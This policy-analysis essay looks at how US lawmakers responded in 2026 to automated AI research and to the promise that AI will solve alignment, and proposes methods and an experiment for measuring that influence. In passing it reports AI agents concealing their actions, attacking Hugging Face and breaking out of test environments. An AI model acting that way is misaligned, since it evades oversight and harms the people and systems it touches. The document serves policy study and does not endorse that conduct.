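By September 2026, more lawmakers were hearing about automated research than ever. That month, OpenAI said it had its AI research intern and described its plan for automated alignment to policymakers. Witnesses told senators how companies planned to automate the rest of AI research. If hearing about AI that does research were enough to make lawmakers less worried about AI risk, the effect should have been visible by then.

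Several lawmakers instead treated automated AI development as a danger. Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan proposed the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have NIST track how well AI can build new AI. Whitesides's office presents the bill as a direct response to the July letter in which AI company staff asked for ways to slow automated AI development. Harrigan, a Republican, said the country had to understand what was happening "before the technology outruns our ability to measure it". When Amodei called for slower progress in September, some lawmakers answered that slowing down was not enough and asked for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026).

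In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to react the same way and try to slow AI in the near future, perhaps because policymakers "start hearing about recursive self-improvement". Leicht opposes a pause and thinks many proposals for slowing down are flawed, so he isn't predicting the outcome he wants.

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) writes that he has spent four years learning from experts, companies and researchers, many of them in his state, California, and that he has been hearing about an existential threat for years. He had more chances than most senators to hear that AI would solve alignment, and he went on to propose a law requiring government approval before any advanced model is released. But he may have sought out people who were worried, and one senator's case can't show how contact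 with companies affects other senators.

It is also impossible to say how much of the alarm came from automated AI research. Within about two weeks in September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning, new reports described how OpenAI's agents had tried to conceal what they had done, and Amodei and Altman both called for slower development. Any of these events could have worried lawmakers who had never thought about automated AI research.

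The events of autumn 2026 are better evidence of how lawmakers react to automated research in general than of how they react to the promise that AI will solve alignment. Lawmakers heard mostly from people who thought automation was dangerous, and OpenAI attached conditions when it brought up alignment. Few people told Congress without qualification that AI would solve alignment, and a senator who heard only that might have reacted differently.

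### What the bills would do

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three detailed bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a large change from the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June.

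Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. Both rely on independent organizations to examine the models. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models caused to outsiders.

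The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these three that deals directly with recursive self-improvement. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research and development.

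Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already gone further in September, when they proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would also ban AI with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people or modify its own functions.

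A bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, is much narrower. Solender reports that it would require developers to give any AI system a "kill switch" that a person can activate. The switch would apply to any dangerous system, whether or not it was doing AI research.

| Proposal | How it treats AI that does AI research | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised) | No specific rule reported | Obernolte not formally on the new version |
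| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | No specific rule reported | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | As a danger that CAISI could restrict or ban | Discussion draft |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (Whitesides, Harrigan) | As a possible danger to measure | Proposed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | As a danger: bans AI that can modify itself and pauses advanced development | Proposed; little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress |
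| Kill switch bill (Lieu, Moran) | No specific rule reported | Introduced in the House |

California may be the first to restrict automated research. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that on December 7, state senators introduced bills that would pause self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight and require emergency shutdown plans.

### Room for AI that does safety research

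A lawmaker who relied on automated alignment would want to protect it, for example by exempting safety research from a pause. No such exemption appears in the summaries and news reports about these bills, though a short summary could leave one out.

The Sanders-Casar bill would probably end automated alignment as companies imagine it. Its sponsors define superintelligence to include AI that matches people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". An AI that could replace human alignment researchers might well meet that definition, even if it was no smarter than they were. The bill's pause would also delay the less capable systems that companies want to use before they have such an AI. Sanders and Casar either don't expect AI to solve alignment or think building the AI to do it is too dangerous.

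The SAFE AI Act leaves more room for AI to work on alignment, because CAISI could limit work on capabilities while letting AI continue alignment research under human supervision. A developer who believed the conditional form of the promise could accept such a rule, since that form also requires people to check AI's work. CAISI would still have to decide which projects counted as alignment research, and a company could relabel capabilities work to avoid the limits.

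The closest thing to an exemption is in a company's proposal. Amodei wants a legal waiting period before developers can use a new frontier model to improve the next one. He suggests 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. If the law, like Anthropic's commitment, covered only capabilities research, developers could use each new model for alignment research for two or three months before using it to improve its successor. A legislator who hoped AI would help solve alignment could vote for this and still regulate AI more strictly than any current law does.

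In September, the lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws appealed to AI developers for an independently verified agreement to slow frontier AI "until safety research catches up" (Office of Sen. Scott Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*).

### No vote in Congress

None of these federal bills has become law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that haven't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three frontier bills with sponsors from both parties, and only one of its sponsors is a Republican. Its sponsors released the draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

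Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly, the rules that could limit automated AI research might take effect after that research was already automated. Most of the act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress had passed it the day the draft came out, they would have taken effect in June 2028, three months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. The commerce secretary could, however, issue emergency orders to stop a dangerous model almost immediately.

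That delay is weak evidence that lawmakers expected AI to make itself safe, since a new regulator needs time to hire experts and write rules, and long start dates are normal. The sponsors' statements don't suggest complacency either. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complains that companies regulate themselves even as their models "break out of test environments", and says that Americans' safety should never depend on "a company's promise". She was talking about voluntary safety policies, but her objection would also apply to a company's plan to have AI solve alignment.

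The White House did more than Trump's posts about a hoax would suggest. Amodei writes that it agreed with China in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and that it endorsed outside evaluators working inside AI companies. By December, its superintelligence task force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's licensing bill would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing. The administration's approach was very different in early 2025 under the same president, so something other than a change of president must explain the shift. The obvious candidates are the abilities of Mythos and the summer's incidents.

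### The case for a joint select committee

Several House and Senate committees share responsibility for AI, so a broad bill may have to get past all of them. A joint select committee would bring together members of both chambers to work only on AI. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues for one in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* because it considers automated AI research and development a threat serious and urgent enough to call for decisive action.

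On December 7, Senator Elissa Slotkin called for a joint committee on AI with "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight", like the one Congress created for nuclear energy in the 1940s. Slotkin (2026) considers this the first step toward real guardrails. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could send bills to the full House and Senate, which joint and select committees usually can't do. An AI committee without that power could hold hearings and recommend a law, but the existing committees would still decide what to do with the recommendation.

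Congress abolished the nuclear committee in 1977, after critics complained that it had become too close to the industry it oversaw. An AI committee could have the same problem. Its members would learn enough to ask hard questions about automated alignment, but companies would have far fewer people to persuade.

Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, prefers a commission with members from inside and outside government. She cites the commissions that rethought national security after the Cold War and the September 11 attacks. She also wants Congress to take some steps right away, including requiring independent reviewers inside AI companies. Without such steps, lawmakers could put off acting until a new committee or commission issues its report. In September, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had not decided whether to create a select committee if his party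 won the majority. Democrats won it and take over in January.

### Would Congress have done more without the promise?

Concern about AI rose in 2026, but it could have risen more if no company had said that AI would help solve alignment. The timing of events can't rule this out, because nobody can observe what would have happened that autumn without the promise.

The best support for this reply is that the alarm hardly reached the people who schedule votes. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by September 17. House Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote that month on a narrow bill about data centers. Senators didn't expect their own AI bills to move either, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the promise reassured only Johnson, the Senate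 majority leader and the president, it could have stopped a law even as hundreds of other lawmakers became more worried.

But Congress passed no law on frontier AI safety in 2023 or 2024 either, when Democrats controlled the Senate and Republicans the House, or in 2025, when companies rarely mentioned automated alignment to governments. Congress failed to act whether the promise was more or less prominent. It faced its usual obstacles throughout, such as party divisions and disputes over state laws. Members no longer divide strictly by party on AI. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes one possible alliance of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to slow AI, and another of members from both parties who want to speed up its adoption.

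President Trump may have assumed that someone would solve alignment. At the United Nations in September, he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Winning would do a country little good if nobody could control the result. But he didn't say who would make superintelligence controllable, or how, and he may not have thought of control as a problem.

Companies also have more direct ways to weaken a law. In October, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. A member of Congress could adopt that text, and so weaken the law, without having any opinion on whether AI can solve alignment.

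## Why is the influence hard to detect, and what methods could find it?

If the promise that AI will solve alignment has changed what governments do, it may have left little evidence. Companies brief officials in private, a decision not to regulate usually has several causes, and nobody has to write down why they never drafted a bill. Searching public statements can show that a lawmaker heard or repeated the promise, but finding no mention of it is only weak evidence that it had no effect. Interviews and internal records could reveal more about particular decisions. An experiment on state legislators could test whether the promise makes lawmakers less willing to regulate, but not whether it has already had that effect in Congress.

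### Why an effect could go unseen

Much of what companies tell policymakers never reaches a transcript. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), AI policy experts describe private meetings, dinners and other social events where industry representatives talk to policymakers. The paper also reports that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If so, public statements are also a biased sample of what officials hear.

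Even a complete record of these conversations wouldn't show which argument changed someone's decision. Suppose a senator believes that a bill would help China, that it would hurt companies in her state, and that AI will solve alignment. If any one of these beliefs is enough to make her vote no, the promise about alignment has no effect on her vote, even if she cites it in a speech. Another senator might need two reasons to oppose a popular bill, so the promise could decide his vote even if he talks only about China. Someone who judged the promise's influence by their speeches would be wrong about both senators.

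Researchers have no comparison group, because there is only one Congress. Opposing influences may also cancel each other out. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, points out that an interest group that fails to get what it wants may still have prevented something worse. Similarly, the promise that AI will solve alignment could have weakened a bill that whistleblowers had made stricter, leaving the final text about as strict as the original.

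Inaction is especially hard to study because an aide's decision not to draft a bill may leave no record, unlike a roll-call vote against one. Dür describes a similar problem in the European Union, where researchers can choose cases from a database of the European Commission's proposals. The database doesn't include ideas that lobbyists stopped before the Commission proposed them, so a study based on it will underestimate lobbyists' influence. Officials may also give way before anyone asks. Dür thinks the Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react to any proposal for reforming agricultural policy, so those lobbies can have influence without doing anything a researcher could observe.

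### How little silence proves

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. Let H be the hypothesis that the promise affected at least one important decision about AI regulation, and let E be the evidence. Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

The numbers that follow are illustrative and don't come from data. Someone starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that H is true. A search of the public record then finds no lawmaker who cites the promise as a reason for a decision. If the promise had no effect, this silence is very likely, say 95%. But if it did have an effect, silence is still fairly likely, say 60%, because lawmakers may have heard the promise in private and given other reasons in public. The new estimate is

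(0.60 × 0.30) ÷ (0.60 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.70) = 0.18 ÷ 0.845 ≈ 21%

The search has lowered the estimate by only nine percentage points.

Now suppose that someone finds an internal memo in which an official gives the promise as the reason for dropping a rule. Such a memo is unlikely to turn up even if the promise had an effect, so give it a probability of 20%. If the promise had no effect, the probability might be 1%, since an official could cite the promise to justify a decision already made for other reasons. Starting from 30% again, the estimate becomes

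(0.20 × 0.30) ÷ (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.70) = 0.06 ÷ 0.067 ≈ 90%

Finding the memo would therefore be far more informative than a long, fruitless search of speeches. Searching for it without success would lower the estimate only to about 26%.

Finding no evidence of influence is a stronger reason to doubt it when the search is more thorough. If researchers could read lawmakers' emails and question their aides, they would probably find an effect if there was one. Suppose they would miss it only 20% of the time. Finding nothing would then lower the estimated probability of an effect from 30% to about 8%. Dür warns that researchers who reconstruct decisions step by step can mistake a gap in their sources for evidence that nobody had influence, when the lobbying took place in private.

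People can reasonably disagree about all of these inputs. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* cautions that researchers cannot specify the probabilities unambiguously in this kind of qualitative work. Someone who started out 60% confident that the influence exists would still be about 49% confident after the search of public statements found nothing. The calculation is useful mainly because it makes people state how visible they would expect the influence to be.

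The available methods differ in what they could find:

| Method | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Searching transcripts and public documents | Exposure, uptake and stated reliance | Misses private conversations and unstated reasons |
| Tracing copied wording | Uptake | Shows where words came from, but not why someone used them |
| Lobbying records | Opportunities for exposure | Do not record what lobbyists said |
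| Freedom-of-information requests | Exposure, reliance and sometimes evidence of an effect | Cannot reach many of the most useful documents |
| Interviews | Reliance, and evidence of an effect if independent accounts agree | Faulty memories and self-serving answers |
| Experiments | The effect of a message under test conditions | Cannot show what caused a past decision |

### Searching transcripts and tracing copied wording

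Transcripts are easy to search, and anyone can repeat the work. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is a thematic analysis of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings from 2023 and 2024. A researcher could go through the same hearings and mark every promise that AI will solve alignment.

Deciding what to mark takes judgment, however. For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), two people read each of 100 news articles and chose, from a list of 27, the ways companies were influencing regulation. At first, the two chose exactly the same items for only 21 articles and had no item in common for 35. They settled their disagreements by discussion. People looking for the promise would have similar trouble with borderline remarks, such as Yoshua Bengio's about using AI against rogue AI.

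Birhane and colleagues also recorded the arguments for lighter regulation that articles reported. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16% of articles, and that it creates red tape, in 15%. None of the 11 recurring arguments was that AI will solve alignment. The closest was that regulators should wait for the technology to mature. This suggests that the promise was not a common public argument against regulation. However, 75 of the articles were Reuters stories from periods around the first three global AI summits, and companies may have argued differently elsewhere. Birhane and colleagues also say their results can't show whether any of these arguments affected regulation.

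Software can find phrases that first appear in a company's document and later in a speech or a bill. This would work well for an unusual phrase such as OpenAI's "automated alignment researcher", but badly for a sentence like "AI will help make AI safe", which two people could easily write independently. Even an exact match, say with the draft bill that Anthropic circulated, would leave the lawmaker's motive unclear. Bills contain few reasons, so speeches and committee reports are better places to look for it.

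Companies also give reasons when government agencies ask for public comments. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI, including some unpublished comments they got through freedom-of-information requests. They extracted the sources each comment cited. Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length.

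Researchers could search these comments for the promise that AI will solve alignment, but they would need to search the full text as well as the citations, because a company can make that promise without citing anything. Tran and colleagues suggest that some commenters rely on assertion or on their own authority.

If a comment promised that AI would solve alignment and the agency then issued a weak rule, that would not prove the comment had influence, because the agency may have already planned a weak rule. An agency's reply to a comment also does not show that the comment changed anything. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments were accompanied by no change to the binding text.

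### Lobbying and freedom-of-information records

Lobbying records can at least show who had access. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. They also cite a count showing that 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry.

A meeting with an AI company gives a lawmaker a chance to hear that AI will solve alignment, but the company may not bring it up. US lobbyists have to report the issues and bills they work on, but not the arguments they make or which members of Congress they meet. Their filings might show that OpenAI lobbied the Senate on an AI bill, but not whether its lobbyists talked about alignment, China or the price of electricity.

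Freedom-of-information requests can produce the missing detail, such as emails, briefing notes and successive drafts of a rule. The drafts would be especially valuable because they can show both a change and the reason for it. For example, an official might have deleted a testing requirement and written in the margin that developers expected AI to solve the problem.

The US Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress or to the president's closest advisers, and federal agencies can withhold many documents about internal deliberations. UK departments can also withhold material on policy they are still developing. These rules let officials discuss options frankly, but they also keep secret the kind of memo that would raise the estimate from 30% to 90%. Requests are more likely to succeed at agencies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and they may reveal what a company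 submitted even when they don't reveal what officials thought of it.

### Asking people who were there

Wei and colleagues chose interviews because most information about industry influence is not public. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, mostly with people from research organizations, think tanks and advocacy groups. One interviewee was a congressional staffer and another had been one. No interviewee worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues showed the experts a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

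Experts in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting, which means shaping the problems and solutions that policymakers discuss. For example, they described companies arguing that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China, or that safety and innovation conflict. Experts named advocacy, including private meetings, in 13 interviews, influence through academic research in 10, and companies' control over information about their systems in 9.

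One expert described executives who oppose regulation and claim that the engineers who build AI aren't worried, because they understand how it works. This is the closest argument Wei and colleagues report to the promise that AI will solve alignment. It relies on policymakers trusting technical people, but it doesn't involve AI doing alignment research. The interviews took place about six months after OpenAI announced its four-year goal, so if automated alignment had been a major lobbying argument by then, an interviewee might well have mentioned it.

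The study did not measure whether any lawmaker heard the promise, believed it or acted on it. Experts in the 15 interviews widely considered agenda-setting important, but the interviews do not show how much it changed policy. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US AI policy, in the sense of turning it against the public interest, although many worried about how much influence industry had. Only two of them had worked in Congress, so the study is better evidence of what companies appeared to be doing than of why lawmakers made their decisions.

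Researchers studying the promise's influence could begin with a few clear policy changes, such as the weakening of New York's RAISE Act or of the White House's plan for 90-day model reviews. They would interview the aides, officials and lobbyists involved in each one. They should ask how each change came about before mentioning automated alignment, since a leading question could suggest the answer. If an aide recalled dropping a clause after a company's briefing, and a lobbyist's notes from that week described the same conversation, the two accounts together would be strong evidence.

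One account would not be enough, Dür explains, because lobbyists may exaggerate their influence to impress the members who pay for their work, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Decision-makers prefer to appear independent. People also forget, or remember events in light of what happened later. An official who relied on the promise before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face might be embarrassed to admit it now, so former staff may be more forthcoming.

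Dür recommends combining methods. Reconstructing a decision from interviews and documents tends to miss influence, while comparing the outcome with what a group wanted tends to exaggerate it. Using both could correct some of the error, but it takes so much work that researchers could study only a few decisions this way.

### Two experiments with real legislators

In an experiment, researchers choose at random which legislators receive a message. This creates the comparison group that history lacks, so any difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the message.

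Two researchers at Purdue University did this with AI policy in late 2021 (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). They worked with a nonpartisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Each legislator received one of six messages at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI. Some messages told a story, such as growing competition between the US and China, or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave expert information and a fact sheet. A control group got only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website.

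Schiff and Schiff recorded whether legislators clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. The stories increased engagement by 30% relative to the control message, so if 10 in 100 legislators would have responded to the control message, about 13 would have responded to a story. Expert information did about as well. In both parties, messages about social and ethical issues worked as well as messages about economics and geopolitics. Legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more likely to engage.

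These results suggest that a simple story can compete with technical detail for a legislator's attention, and "AI will solve alignment" is a simple story about a technical subject. But the experiment measured attention, not agreement or support for any bill. A legislator might click on a story about China and then vote for strict rules. None of the messages Schiff and Schiff describe was about AI solving alignment, and the experiment took place about a year and a half before OpenAI announced its Superalignment team.

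*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) came closer to measuring decisions, though not about AI. In a southeastern state, an advocate for veterans and a legislative staffer gave the same information about veterans' bills to different legislators, chosen at random. The advocate knew many of the legislators and briefed them in person, but the briefings did not make them more likely to cosponsor the bills. The staffer's briefings increased cosponsorship by about four percentage points.

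In three more experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators in a northeastern state about education funding, and the researchers counted tweets in support. The emails had no significant effect. In the last experiment, nobody in either group tweeted, which shows that a study needs to measure something legislators might plausibly do.

If AI policy works in the same way, the promise may be more persuasive when a trusted aide repeats it than when a company makes it. The setting could matter too. Camp and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that found that lobbying legislators' staff worked over dinner but not in the capitol building. So even if an email experiment found no effect, a chief executive's private assurances could still have one.

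### Why Congress is too small

Congress would be the ideal place to test the promise, but it has too few members. Suppose researchers want to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If they measure support for a bill on a 100-point scale and the standard deviation is 25 points, this means a difference of five points, which is about as much as one could hope for from a single briefing. They want an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. They need

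2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 392

people in each group, or 784 in all. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success.

Even an experiment with all 535 voting members of Congress could reliably detect only effects of about 0.24 standard deviations or more, and most members would never answer. *How New Issues Become Polarized* draws on a survey of AI policy that reached 129 state legislators in 44 states. An experiment with that many people could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more, which is 12 points on the 100-point scale. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports 524 responses in one year and 504 in the next, so local officials may be easier to recruit, but they have little to do with regulating advanced AI.

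Congress employs thousands of staff, who do much of the work on bills. But aides in the same office talk to each other, so researchers would have to give everyone in an office the same message. If two aides per office took part and their views were moderately similar (a correlation of 0.3), the study would need about 30% more people. That comes to roughly 1,020 aides from 510 offices, which is nearly every office in Congress.

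State legislators are more practical to study, because 784 of them would be about 11% of the total. Some also make decisions that directly affect AI developers, since California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models. However, state legislators have less reason to think about military competition with China, and many have few staff and short sessions. They may know less about AI than a senator who has attended years of briefings, and so react more strongly to a new argument. The average effect on them would also be weak evidence of the effect on the few people in Washington who can stop a bill.

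### A feasible study

A nonpartisan organization that already advises state legislators could send them a short briefing on a bill that would require AI developers to test their most advanced models and report serious accidents. The briefing would explain that nobody has yet shown how to align systems much more capable than people. Legislators would be assigned at random to one of three versions, which differ in a single paragraph of the same length:

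| Group | The paragraph that differs |
|---|---|
| Comparison | How AI companies use AI to write software |
| Strong form | Some people in the industry expect AI to do the remaining research and solve alignment |
| Conditional form | AI may help solve alignment if people can check its work or if companies slow down |

Researchers would mainly measure support for the bill, on a 100-point scale. They would also ask when the bill should take effect, whether the state should be able to order a pause, and how likely it is that someone will solve alignment in time. The last question measures the first step in the suspected mechanism, a change in belief. If the strong form made legislators more optimistic about alignment but no less supportive of the bill, the mechanism would have failed at the next step. The researchers could later check who cosponsored AI bills, although few legislators might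 have the chance to cosponsor one.

Three groups of 392 would require 1,176 legislators, or 16% of the total, which is probably unrealistic. The researchers could reduce this number by asking about support for AI regulation a few weeks before the briefing and taking the answers into account. If the earlier answers had a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones, the required sample would shrink by a factor of

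1 − 0.7² = 0.51

to about 200 people per group, or 600 in all. Recruiting 8% of state legislators would still be difficult, but having a familiar organization send the briefing should help.

The researchers would have to be careful because their subjects write laws. Every statement in the briefings should be true, including the reports of what people in the industry expect. All the legislators should receive the best arguments for and against automated alignment as soon as they have answered, well before any vote.

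If the strong form reduced support for the bill and the conditional form did not, that would suggest that the promise reassures people mainly when its conditions have been dropped. Both forms might instead increase support, by reminding legislators that the problem is unsolved and that companies plan to rely on AI to solve it. If neither form made a difference, the researchers could conclude that one written paragraph has little effect, but they could not rule out an effect from years of private conversations.

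Even a large effect would show only that the promise can change legislators' minds. To find out whether the promise changed a real decision, researchers would need to know who heard it and what they did next. They could start their interviews with the offices where documents show that somebody heard it, such as those of the five senators whose letter to OpenAI cited the announcement of its Superalignment team.
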